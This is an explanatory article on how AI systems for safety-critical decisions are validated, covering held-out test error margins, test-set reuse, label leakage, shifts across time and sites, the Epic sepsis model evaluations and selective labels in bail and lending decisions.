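# Validating AI for safety-critical decisions: held-out test sets, prospective trials and outcome-based evaluation

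## What validating a high-stakes AI system has to show

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use. The stakes are highest where a wrong decision can injure people or deprive them of their liberty. Hospitals use AI to help decide whom to treat, courts consult risk scores before they release a defendant, welfare offices rank claimants for investigation, and software steers and brakes cars. Developers usually test such systems on a held-out test set, which consists of past cases kept out of training. The test is cheap and quick, but a good score shows only that the model's outputs matched the recorded answers for those cases, not that anyone fares better once the system is in use. Far fewer studies test whether people fare better. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 review of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 2.4% were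 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the system's help.

### One decision from start to finish

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model meant to predict sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model's second version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their figures make it possible to trace a single decision most of the way to its outcome.

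The chain starts with the patient's record and ends with whether the patient recovers. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. Every 15 minutes the model turns them into a score between 0 and 100. When the score passes a chosen threshold, an alert goes to a clinician, who may examine the patient, order cultures and antibiotics, or carry on as before.

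Even a good model can fail if its inputs arrive too late. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, has come back yet, but some patients already meet the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients, who had no usable prediction before sepsis set in, made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

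Although each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold.

At the 60% threshold, only 13% to 26% of the encounters the model flagged involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours, and people who get that many false alarms may stop paying attention. A correct alert can also be useless if the clinician has already noticed the sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the model's timing with the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Among the cases that the model caught, its median lead was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan, so there was often time to act. The study was not designed to measure the model's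 effect on deaths, so it does not show whether acting earlier saved anyone.

Some systems operate without a clinician. In its glossary of AI terms, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, distinguishes between assistive products, which inform a human decision, and autonomous ones, which can act without human intervention. An autonomous product might identify normal X-rays and write the reports without a radiologist. A driverless car is also autonomous. With no person between the output and the action, nobody can catch an error, but there is also no risk that someone will misread or ignore the output.

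### Three claims, three kinds of study

People who call a system "validated" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts well on past cases. Held-out test sets and external validation can both support it. External validation means scoring the model on past data from a place or period not used in its development, and it is the harder test. The first version of Epic's sepsis model passed internal benchmarks. But when outside researchers scored it on 38,455 hospitalisations in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

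A stronger claim, that the model predicts well on live cases, requires prospective evaluation on cases that arrive after the researchers have fixed the model and the analysis plan. Running the model live reveals faults that don't show up in archived data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists inputs that fail to arrive reliably, patterns of missing data that change in real time, and delays or alert volumes that make a system impractical. Researchers often evaluate a model prospectively in a silent trial, running it without showing its output to the people making decisions. Wong and colleagues could not run a silent trial because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care.

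The claim that matters to the people affected by an AI system is that using it makes people better off. Outcome-based evaluation tests this by comparing what happens to people when the system is used with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so a randomised trial uses a control group. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports one such trial, of an AI alert for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of those in the alert group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

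### How researchers score a prediction

Developers build a model from training data and estimate its performance on test data, which the algorithm never receives during training. Before testing, they often use tuning data to compare a few candidate models. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call the tuning data the "validation" set, but the FDA avoids this usage because "validation" means something else in its regulations.

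Evaluators judge an AI system's outputs right or wrong by comparing them with a reference standard, such as a biopsy or an expert panel's verdict. The reference standard is meant to be the best available way of establishing the truth, but it can still be poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, discusses a label that picks up only 27% of the disease found by examining tissue under a microscope. A model that reproduced this label perfectly would score 100% against it and miss nearly three-quarters of the disease.

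Most of the common measures are calculated from a two-by-two table of predicted against actual outcomes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, on 894 women. It counts a woman as high risk if her estimated probability of malignancy is 10% or more.

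| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460 (64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 414 of 578 (72%). Sensitivity and specificity apply to cases whose true status is known, but the surgeon has to decide before anyone knows the truth about the tumour. Positive predictive value applies to any flagged case, so the surgeon can use it at that point.

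The 10% threshold carries a medical judgement. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one. With that exchange rate in hand, Van Calster and colleagues compute a model's net benefit, where *t* is the threshold and *n* the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery without a model. This small difference is worth having. Using the model spares 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation, but leads to lesser surgery for 20 women with malignant ones. If each of these 20 errors counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 296 − 180 = 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women.

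The most widely quoted measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although no woman would then come near the threshold for advanced surgery.

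Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal that fault. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of disease to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have it. ADNEX did less well on calibration than its AUC suggests, because there were 23% more malignant tumours among the 894 women than its probabilities implied.

Measured performance also depends on what counts as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. Nurses and doctors see the predictions one at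 a time, so the lower figures are closer to what they experience.

### The same model among common and rare cases

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on how common positive cases are, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With both at 90% and half of 1,000 cases positive, the model flags 450 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives, so 90% of its flags are correct. With only 1% of cases positive, it flags 9 of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives, so 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Accuracy is no help either, because at 1% prevalence a rule that flags nobody is right 99% of the time, while the model is right 90% of the time.

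Epic's sepsis model had a specificity of 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but only 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, so four out of five flagged encounters were false alarms.

Validation can easily mislead when the test cases come from a different group than the people the system is for. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe AI that looks for structural heart disease in an ECG. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs about 20 times as much as an ECG. Correct answers exist only for patients who had the scan, but the tool is meant to screen the ECGs of people nobody has thought to scan. The disease's prevalence differs between the two groups, so a positive predictive value measured on scanned patients may not hold for the rest.

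### A decision aid is an intervention

A sepsis alert is meant to change what a clinician does, and in that respect it is more like a drug than a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather. Joshi and colleagues argue that a system that alters decisions about a patient is an intervention on the patient, so measuring its effect is a causal question that ordinary held-out metrics cannot settle. Van Calster and colleagues, who are mostly statisticians and epidemiologists, agree. They consider it inappropriate to conclude from good AUC and calibration that a model can aid decisions about ovarian surgery.

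The same gap exists outside medicine. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe an employer whose model predicts how long people stay in a job. Even if the predictions are accurate, they don't show whether rejecting applicants with low scores leads to better results, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and their other job options.

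A patient's care depends on both the model and how the hospital uses it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which switching on a visible alert for septic shock made practically no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports another trial, in which the hospital paired a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The message is a plausible reason for the different results, but the trials also differ in other ways, so they cannot prove it.

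A model that performs well on its own can also fail to help the people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and had some of them consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. The final answers of participants who used a model included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may get more information from their users, but tests with medical exam questions and simulated patients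 had not predicted the failure.

Doctors can have the opposite problem and rely on the output too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the model was wrong and cited a source that seemed to support its answer, they resisted the error only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when the answer had no such support.

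Poor AI advice does not necessarily lead to poor decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On 6,928 held-out patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then presented six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Unaided, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation on screen, they did so 56.3% of the time, a difference too small to rule out chance. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8%. When the recommendation was weak, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment. Part of the reason may be that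 the advice made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, as seven participants wrote it had.

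## What a held-out test score proves, and when it stops applying

Evaluation of a model usually starts with a held-out test set. A developer who scores a finished model on a random sample of cases can estimate how it will perform on future cases and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. Pollsters do the same when they question a random sample of voters to estimate how the whole electorate would answer. The method works if the test cases and the future cases are independent draws from one population, and if the developer uses the test set only once.

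### The margin of error

Take a model that gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right. If *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This comes to about 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 94.6% and 95.4%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to both a large neural network and a paper checklist.

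A more cautious calculation uses a concentration bound, which guarantees that a sample average will, with high probability, be close to the true average. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) relies on such bounds. A well-known one, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)), which is 1.4 points for the same 10,000 cases. This margin is wider because it does not use the measured accuracy. Neither margin applies to the training cases, because the developer fitted the model to them.

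The cases also have to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from a single drive may show little more than one road in one kind of weather. Hospital data often include the same patient more than once. If every patient appeared twice and the model gave the same result both times, the 10,000 cases would carry as much information as 5,000, and the margin of error would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.4.

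Even a correct margin of error applies only to the population that supplied the test cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUC of 0.89, with an interval of 0.89 to 0.90, for the second version of Epic's sepsis model across 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. About two-thirds of these were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A ward doctor who relied on the 0.89 would overestimate how well the model performs on these patients.

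### Using the test set more than once

Developers usually try many versions of a model. If they choose the one with the highest test score, part of that score is luck. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 95% and make their mistakes independently, the highest score will typically be about 95.5% on 10,000 test cases and about 97.4% on 500, although the model that gets it is no better than the others.

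If the developer lists all the models before seeing any results, a wider margin corrects for testing them on the same cases. For *k* models and *n* cases, Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(2*k*/0.05) / (2*n*)). With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, that is 2.3 points. Adaptive reuse, in which each result influences the choice of the next model, is harder to correct for, because the developer gradually learns which changes happen to suit these cases.

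In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of a fairly mild form of test-set reuse. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and chose settings such as the learning rate using either separate tuning data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed and the best model stayed the same. But when they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on separate data, 18 of the 40 models changed rank.

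This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which of two models is better. But a hospital deciding whether a model is good enough needs an accurate score, and the average score was too high in all 40 comparisons. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random settings per run. A developer working by hand would let earlier results guide later choices, which could inflate the score more.

One defence is to limit what the developer learns from each test. If the only possible answers are "accept" and "reject", 20 tests can produce about a million different sequences of answers (2 to the power of 20). Hoeffding's margin for a million models on 10,000 cases is 3.0 points, so the test scores will probably stay that close to the true values even if the developer adapts after every answer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of counting for AI agents that keep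 modifying themselves and check each change against the same benchmark. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an older approach, which lets people query the test set only through a differentially private algorithm. Such an algorithm typically adds random noise so that no single case has much effect on the answer.

Counting also helps explain why reusing a test set often does less harm than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses Arora and Zhang's proposal to estimate overfitting from how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A short description can include little about the quirks of individual test cases. The paper also cites evidence that reuse causes less bias when each question has many possible answers. Treatment and release decisions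 are often yes or no, so they get less of this protection.

Detailed feedback makes a test set less safe to reuse. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), when a benchmark scores models on several criteria, the number of test cases needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Simple attacks worked on four language-model benchmarks, even though the attacker saw only restricted results, such as new record scores. Evaluators of a medical model usually want to know its sensitivity, false alarm rate and performance in different groups of patients. If they report all of these to the developer after every attempt, the test set becomes unreliable sooner than if they report only a pass or fail.

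### Leakage and inputs that come too late

A model can also get a misleading score because information about the answers has reached it in some other way. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It collects 20 reviews from 17 fields that describe errors in machine-learning research, affecting 329 papers in all. Leakage was a problem in every field. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because most of the reviews did not check the code or data.

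Leakage can happen in many ways with medical records. If a patient has ten X-rays, and a random split puts seven in the training set and three in the test set, a model may do well on those three by picking up features peculiar to that patient. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, avoided this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set.

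Keeping training and test patients separate does not help if the inputs were recorded after the decision. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals record for billing. On held-out cases from a database of 422,534 admissions, all three reached an AUC of about 0.97, better than published models that had used the same data and many more kinds of input. But staff finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, and some of the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A superficial injury to the cornea was also an important predictor in one model, possibly because staff are more likely to record minor problems when a patient is doing well.

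None of this could help a doctor decide on treatment. Yet of 92 published models that used versions of this database to predict outcomes during a hospital stay, 37 included codes from the same stay, although the database's documentation warns against it.

Ramadan and colleagues had split their data by date of admission and kept patients from the training set out of the test set, but the scores were still far too high. Testing at another hospital would not have exposed the fault if that hospital also finalised its codes after discharge. The remedy is to decide when the prediction will be made, then check when each input's value entered the record. The "present on admission" label that US hospitals give some diagnoses can mislead, because they add it only after they have assigned the codes.

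### Change across time and sites

Future cases may also come from a different population than the test cases, and the difference may not be obvious. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trying to match the original collection process. Fregonara and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because of distribution shift rather than because researchers had overused the old test sets.

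Zhou and colleagues looked for the same problem in six sources of medical data. They simulated training a model on only the records available by a given date, then using it in later years. They compared the results with those of an ordinary random split, which mixes all the years together. The random split mostly gave higher scores than any model of the time could have achieved, because it allowed training on data from the future. Few researchers make this check, and none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in its evaluation.

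A model's performance can change when record-keeping changes, even if patients and their disease stay much the same. In US lung cancer records, predictions of five-year survival improved suddenly in 1988, when registries introduced new codes for the extent of the disease. The registries dropped those codes in 2003, and several models then got much worse. Models trained on all earlier years declined less than those trained on only the previous four, perhaps because their training data included years before the codes existed.

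A random split can even favour the model that will do worse on later data. On the lung cancer data, a neural network narrowly beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, with an AUC of 0.898 against 0.894. When Zhou and colleagues tested both models on later data, logistic regression was ahead after about four years. By contrast, performance was fairly stable on intensive-care records, chest X-rays and data about liver transplant candidates. The first two databases give dates only within three-year ranges, which may hide some of the variation.

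A model's accuracy can also differ between hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' evaluation of the second version of Epic's model, the AUC was 0.82 (interval 0.81 to 0.83) at the University of Michigan and 0.92 (interval 0.92 to 0.93) at MetroHealth. Despite the narrow intervals, neither hospital could have predicted its own result from the other's. The gap probably arose because sepsis that starts before the patient reaches hospital is easier to predict. At MetroHealth, 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

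Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 encounters, its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

The choice of test cases determines which of these problems an evaluation can find:

| Test cases | What a low score can reveal | What the test misses |
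|---|---|---|
| Random split: same place, same period | The model has fitted quirks of its training cases | Change over time, differences between sites |
| Temporal split: same place, later period | New codes, treatments or kinds of patient have made the model worse | Changes still to come, differences between sites |
| External split: another place | The model depends on the first site's patients, equipment or record-keeping | Changes still to come, peculiarities of sites not tested |

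All of these tests miss inputs that arrive too late, unless evaluators check timing separately. Evaluators also can't tell from a low score alone why a model did badly. A model may do badly at a new hospital because the patients are different, laboratory results come back later, or the evaluators there define the disease differently.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had several of these problems at once. Epic released it in 2018, after developing and validating it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it by the time of the first independent validation. Epic's own documents and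 other data it reported with health systems gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published that validation. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, and only 12% of the patients flagged at the hospital's alert threshold had sepsis.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those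 of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. In its view, the threshold they chose would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. Epic is right that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on who has to deal with them. But a higher threshold could not have reduced the share of missed cases, and the AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the fall to 0.63. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whose sepsis the model might have caught in time when clinicians had not. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and for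 each of them the hospital would have had alerts in about 38 hospitalisations.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model had been detecting clinicians' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. The researchers scored the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

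| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The usual practice of counting all predictions up to that point therefore included many made after a clinician had acted. Without those predictions, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

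Clinicians' suspicions may not account for the whole fall. Earlier predictions are based on less data, and the score of a simple comparison model that used no information about clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though the score of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The study covered a single medical centre, and an order for a lactate test is only a rough sign that somebody suspects sepsis.

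Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues scored both versions on the same encounters at four health systems. The second version did better at every site, and AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within that range. When Wong and colleagues left out predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the second version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version's results are still relevant because more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025, while 95 were using the second version for live predictions.

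The new scores may be somewhat too high. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient had sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's live alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not have prompted any orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the AUC there, 0.89, did not fall when the researchers left out predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Leaving out predictions made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75, still far better than the first version's 0.47 at Michigan.

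The Mass General Brigham researchers also scored the same predictions under two other standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94. Changing only the definition shifted the AUC by 0.09, so differing definitions could plausibly explain a good part of the original dispute between Epic and Michigan.

It is less clear how much the local tuning contributes. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86, based on each patient's highest score, without local tuning. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff from repeated alerts. This lowered the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and muting can then suppress the alert that would have come at the right time.

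TechTarget reports on a review of 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. The reviewers' search ended in August 2025, so the review does not cover the 2026 studies of the second version.

### What held-out tests do well

Benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out to explain why they have worked. The book also lists several complaints from critics of static test sets, including that benchmarks reward gaming and that results often fail to carry over to the real world.

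Researchers use held-out test sets partly because they require far fewer resources than clinical trials. Fregonara and colleagues could train and test 36,000 models with about 8,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, while nobody could run 36,000 clinical trials. Researchers can also repeat a test on past cases with one thing changed. Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off time, and the Mass General Brigham researchers changed the definition of sepsis. The hospitals had already stored the scores, so neither analysis required new predictions or put patients at risk.

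Held-out tests are especially useful for rejecting bad models. A model that cannot rank past patients better than chance, using only what was known when the decision was due, is unlikely to do better with new ones. Such a rejection is fair only if the test matches the intended use, so Epic's objections about definitions and thresholds deserved an answer. Epic or its customers could have run Kamran and colleagues' check before 2018 and learned, before the model reached hundreds of hospitals, whether it gave clinicians any early warning.

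## Past records with missing or substitute outcomes

To score a model on past cases, evaluators need to know how each case turned out, but often they know this for only some of them. Nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed until trial would have come back to court, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when outcomes exist only for people who received a particular decision, such as release or a loan. Even a recorded outcome may be a substitute for the one that matters, such as an arrest in place of a crime.

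### Who gets an outcome

Judges try to release the defendants most likely to return to court, so released defendants differ from detained ones. Some of the differences, such as previous convictions, are in the court record, but others are not. A judge may notice that a defendant's family has come to court, or that the defendant seems confused about the next date, and no database stores either fact. Two defendants with identical records may therefore have quite different risks.

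De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on released defendants estimates only how likely people are to fail to appear given that a judge chose to release them. Its users want estimates for all defendants, and the model may be a poor guide to those who were not released.

Retraining on newer data can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example equivalent to a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's model accepts only the smaller group, which is 10% of applicants. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises the model's confidence in its rule to the maximum. Because the rule scores the two groups in opposite directions, this also drives the model's estimate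 of repayment for the other 90% to the minimum. Those applicants never receive loans, so the lender gets no repayment data from them that could correct the estimate.

Medical researchers call their version of the problem partial verification. It occurs when only some patients, usually those flagged by a model or an earlier test, get the test that confirms the disease. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, all 100 have a biopsy, and 60 have cancer. The biopsy results are enough to calculate the positive predictive value, which is 60%. But sensitivity also depends on how many of the 900 untested patients have cancer. If 1% do, the model caught 60 of 69 cases (87%), but if 10% do, it caught only 60 of 150 (40%). An evaluator who counted only the patients with a biopsy would report a sensitivity of 100%, because the model flagged every confirmed case.

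A hospital can fill in missing outcomes by testing a random sample of the unflagged patients, if the test is safe and cheap enough. Courts can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to collect the same kind of data, so researchers have looked for other methods.

### How wrong the score could be

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of the 600 fail to appear. The failure rate among those released is 10%. If judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 6% (60 in 1,000), if none of the 400 detained defendants failed to appear, to 46% (460 in 1,000), if all of them did. We can't narrow this range from the records without some assumption about the detained defendants. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing, so it would be just as wide with a million defendants in the same proportions.

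The same goes for any accuracy figure computed on the 600. If a model predicts correctly for 540 of them, its developer can report an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That margin doesn't account for the other 400, so the model's accuracy on all 1,000 defendants could be anything from 54% to 94%.

These extremes are unlikely, since nobody expects every detained defendant to abscond. The uncertainty also matters less if the model would mostly make the same decisions as the judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates this with loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows which of them was right. The uncertain cases are the applications that the officer refused and the system would have approved, because they have no repayment record.

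In the bail example, suppose an algorithm would also release 600 people: 500 whom the judges released, 30 of whom failed to appear, and 100 whom the judges detained. Following the algorithm would lead to between 30 and 130 failures, compared with the judges' 60. If needless detention counts as an equally serious error, the algorithm makes anywhere from 60 fewer errors than the judges to 140 more. In general, the width of the interval for the difference in error is

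width = (1 + *c*) × share of cases that the judges detained and the algorithm would release

where *c* is the cost of a needless detention relative to a wrongful release. Here that is 2 × 10%, or 20 percentage points.

### Adjusting for what the record shows

One way to get a single answer is to assume that, among defendants with the same record, the judge's choice had nothing to do with who would fail to appear. Statisticians then call the outcomes "missing at random". *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes how selective labels fit this assumption when selection depends only on recorded data. Suppose the 1,000 defendants divide as follows:

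| Charge | Defendants | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 500 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| Serious | 500 | 150 | 33 | 22% |

Each released defendant on a serious charge represents 3.3 people, and each one on a minor charge represents 1.1. Weighting the 60 failures accordingly gives about 110 for serious charges and 30 for minor ones, so the estimated failure rate for all 1,000 defendants is 14% rather than 10%.

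The estimate is too low if judges used unrecorded information to detain the riskier people within each group, as courts hope they do. The method also requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release, because if judges release nobody in a group, there is nobody to give a larger weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

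A more cautious option is to estimate an upper limit on the harm from selection bias. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) does this with limited data about the patients the model is meant for. The researchers test the method by simulating selection in data from All of Us, a US health research programme, which lets them compare the limit with the model's true error.

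### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and someone detained by a strict judge might have been released by a lenient one. Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, used this to compare algorithms with judges. Their method, called contraction, starts with the people released by the most lenient judge and removes those to whom the algorithm gives the highest risk scores until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares failures among the people who remain with failures among those the stricter judge released.

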